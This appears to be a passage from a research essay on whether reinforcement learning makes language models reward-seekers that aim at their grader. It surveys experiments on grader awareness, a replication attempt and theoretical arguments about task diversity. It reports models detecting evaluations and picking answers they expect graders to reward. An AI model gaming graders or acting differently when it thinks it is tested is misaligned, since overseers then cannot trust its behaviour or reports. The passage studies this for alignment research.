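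The documents could have influenced the model in unintended ways. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty often. Højmark and colleagues balanced the length, tone and variety of the documents for each party but can't rule out other differences. In some evaluations, the models also rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents.

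Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, pushing activations away from the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the representation helps guide the model's behaviour, as a pointer would require, but a deceptive model would also use such a representation.

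The result for o3 may not hold for other models. In December 2026, the pseudonymous researcher vigji tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The test used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the finding for o3, but it shows that reinforcement learning of this general kind doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking.

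### Why varied tasks may favour a pointer

The variety of training tasks might explain such differences. Suppose a separate rule for each kind of task takes 200 bits, while a general instruction to work out how a task will be graded and aim for a high grade takes 5,000. With ten kinds of task, the separate rules take 2,000 bits in total, which is shorter than the general instruction. With 1,000 kinds, they take 200,000 bits, which is 40 times as long as the general instruction.

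Training also reinforces the general instruction more often. If training consists of 100,000 successful attempts spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, only 100 of them can reinforce the rule for any one kind, but all 100,000 could reinforce a habit of working out what the grader wants.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects reward-seeking over behaviour that earns reward without aiming for it. In the model, training can select reward-seeking even if it starts out very improbable, provided that the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each halving of the starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by about the same factor. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit in the description of reward-seeking halves its starting probability, and so raises the required diversity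 by about the same percentage. A pointer such as reward-seeking could therefore still be selected if its description were 20 bits longer than its rivals', given enough diversity.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues aim for a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they verified it on several training set-ups and models. Reward-seeking can succeed on every kind of task, but so can a sincere wish to do what users ask, if the grader rewards it. Training on varied tasks therefore favours general goals over narrow rules, and the grader's mistakes help determine which general goal does best.

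Several pointers near the grader would do about equally well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take a family of similar motivations seriously. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, but a model might instead care about something that usually goes along with reward, such as whether training reinforces its behaviour. These motivations can produce the same actions throughout training and different actions later, as can the pointers to Alice's opinion, her rating and the memory cell.

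### Teaching values through reasons

Research on written-in values instead tests whether values that a model learns in one setting carry over to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that compared several ways of teaching older Claude models to behave well. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score too, but did not improve results in separate audits.

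The last result is what we would expect if the model had learned a narrow description of the right answers for one kind of case. The other results suggest that it learned something more general, which could be either a description or a pointer. After reading the constitution, a model might value honesty itself, or it might aim to do whatever the constitution says. It might also have learned what Anthropic's graders are likely to reward. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues, for example by teaching two copies of the model opposite claims about what the constitution says on some minor point.

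Experiments by Højmark and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues measure how models behave, not how many bits it takes to specify their goals, so they can't show that a model adopted a goal because it was short. Reward-seeking could become more common because it is simple, because it works on many tasks, or because earlier training made it easy to reach. To test simplicity on its own, researchers would have to vary the pointer's length while keeping its usefulness and familiarity the same.

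Distinguishing a pointer to the grader from an unrelated goal requires a different test, in which the grader has no power over the model's future. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake should still seek it, while a model that complies only to protect another goal would have no reason to. But the test works only if the model believes that the grader is powerless. Højmark and colleagues found that when they stated the preferences of graders and users openly in a prompt, some models identified the conflict as a test and chose the users' side because they expected graders to reward that choice.
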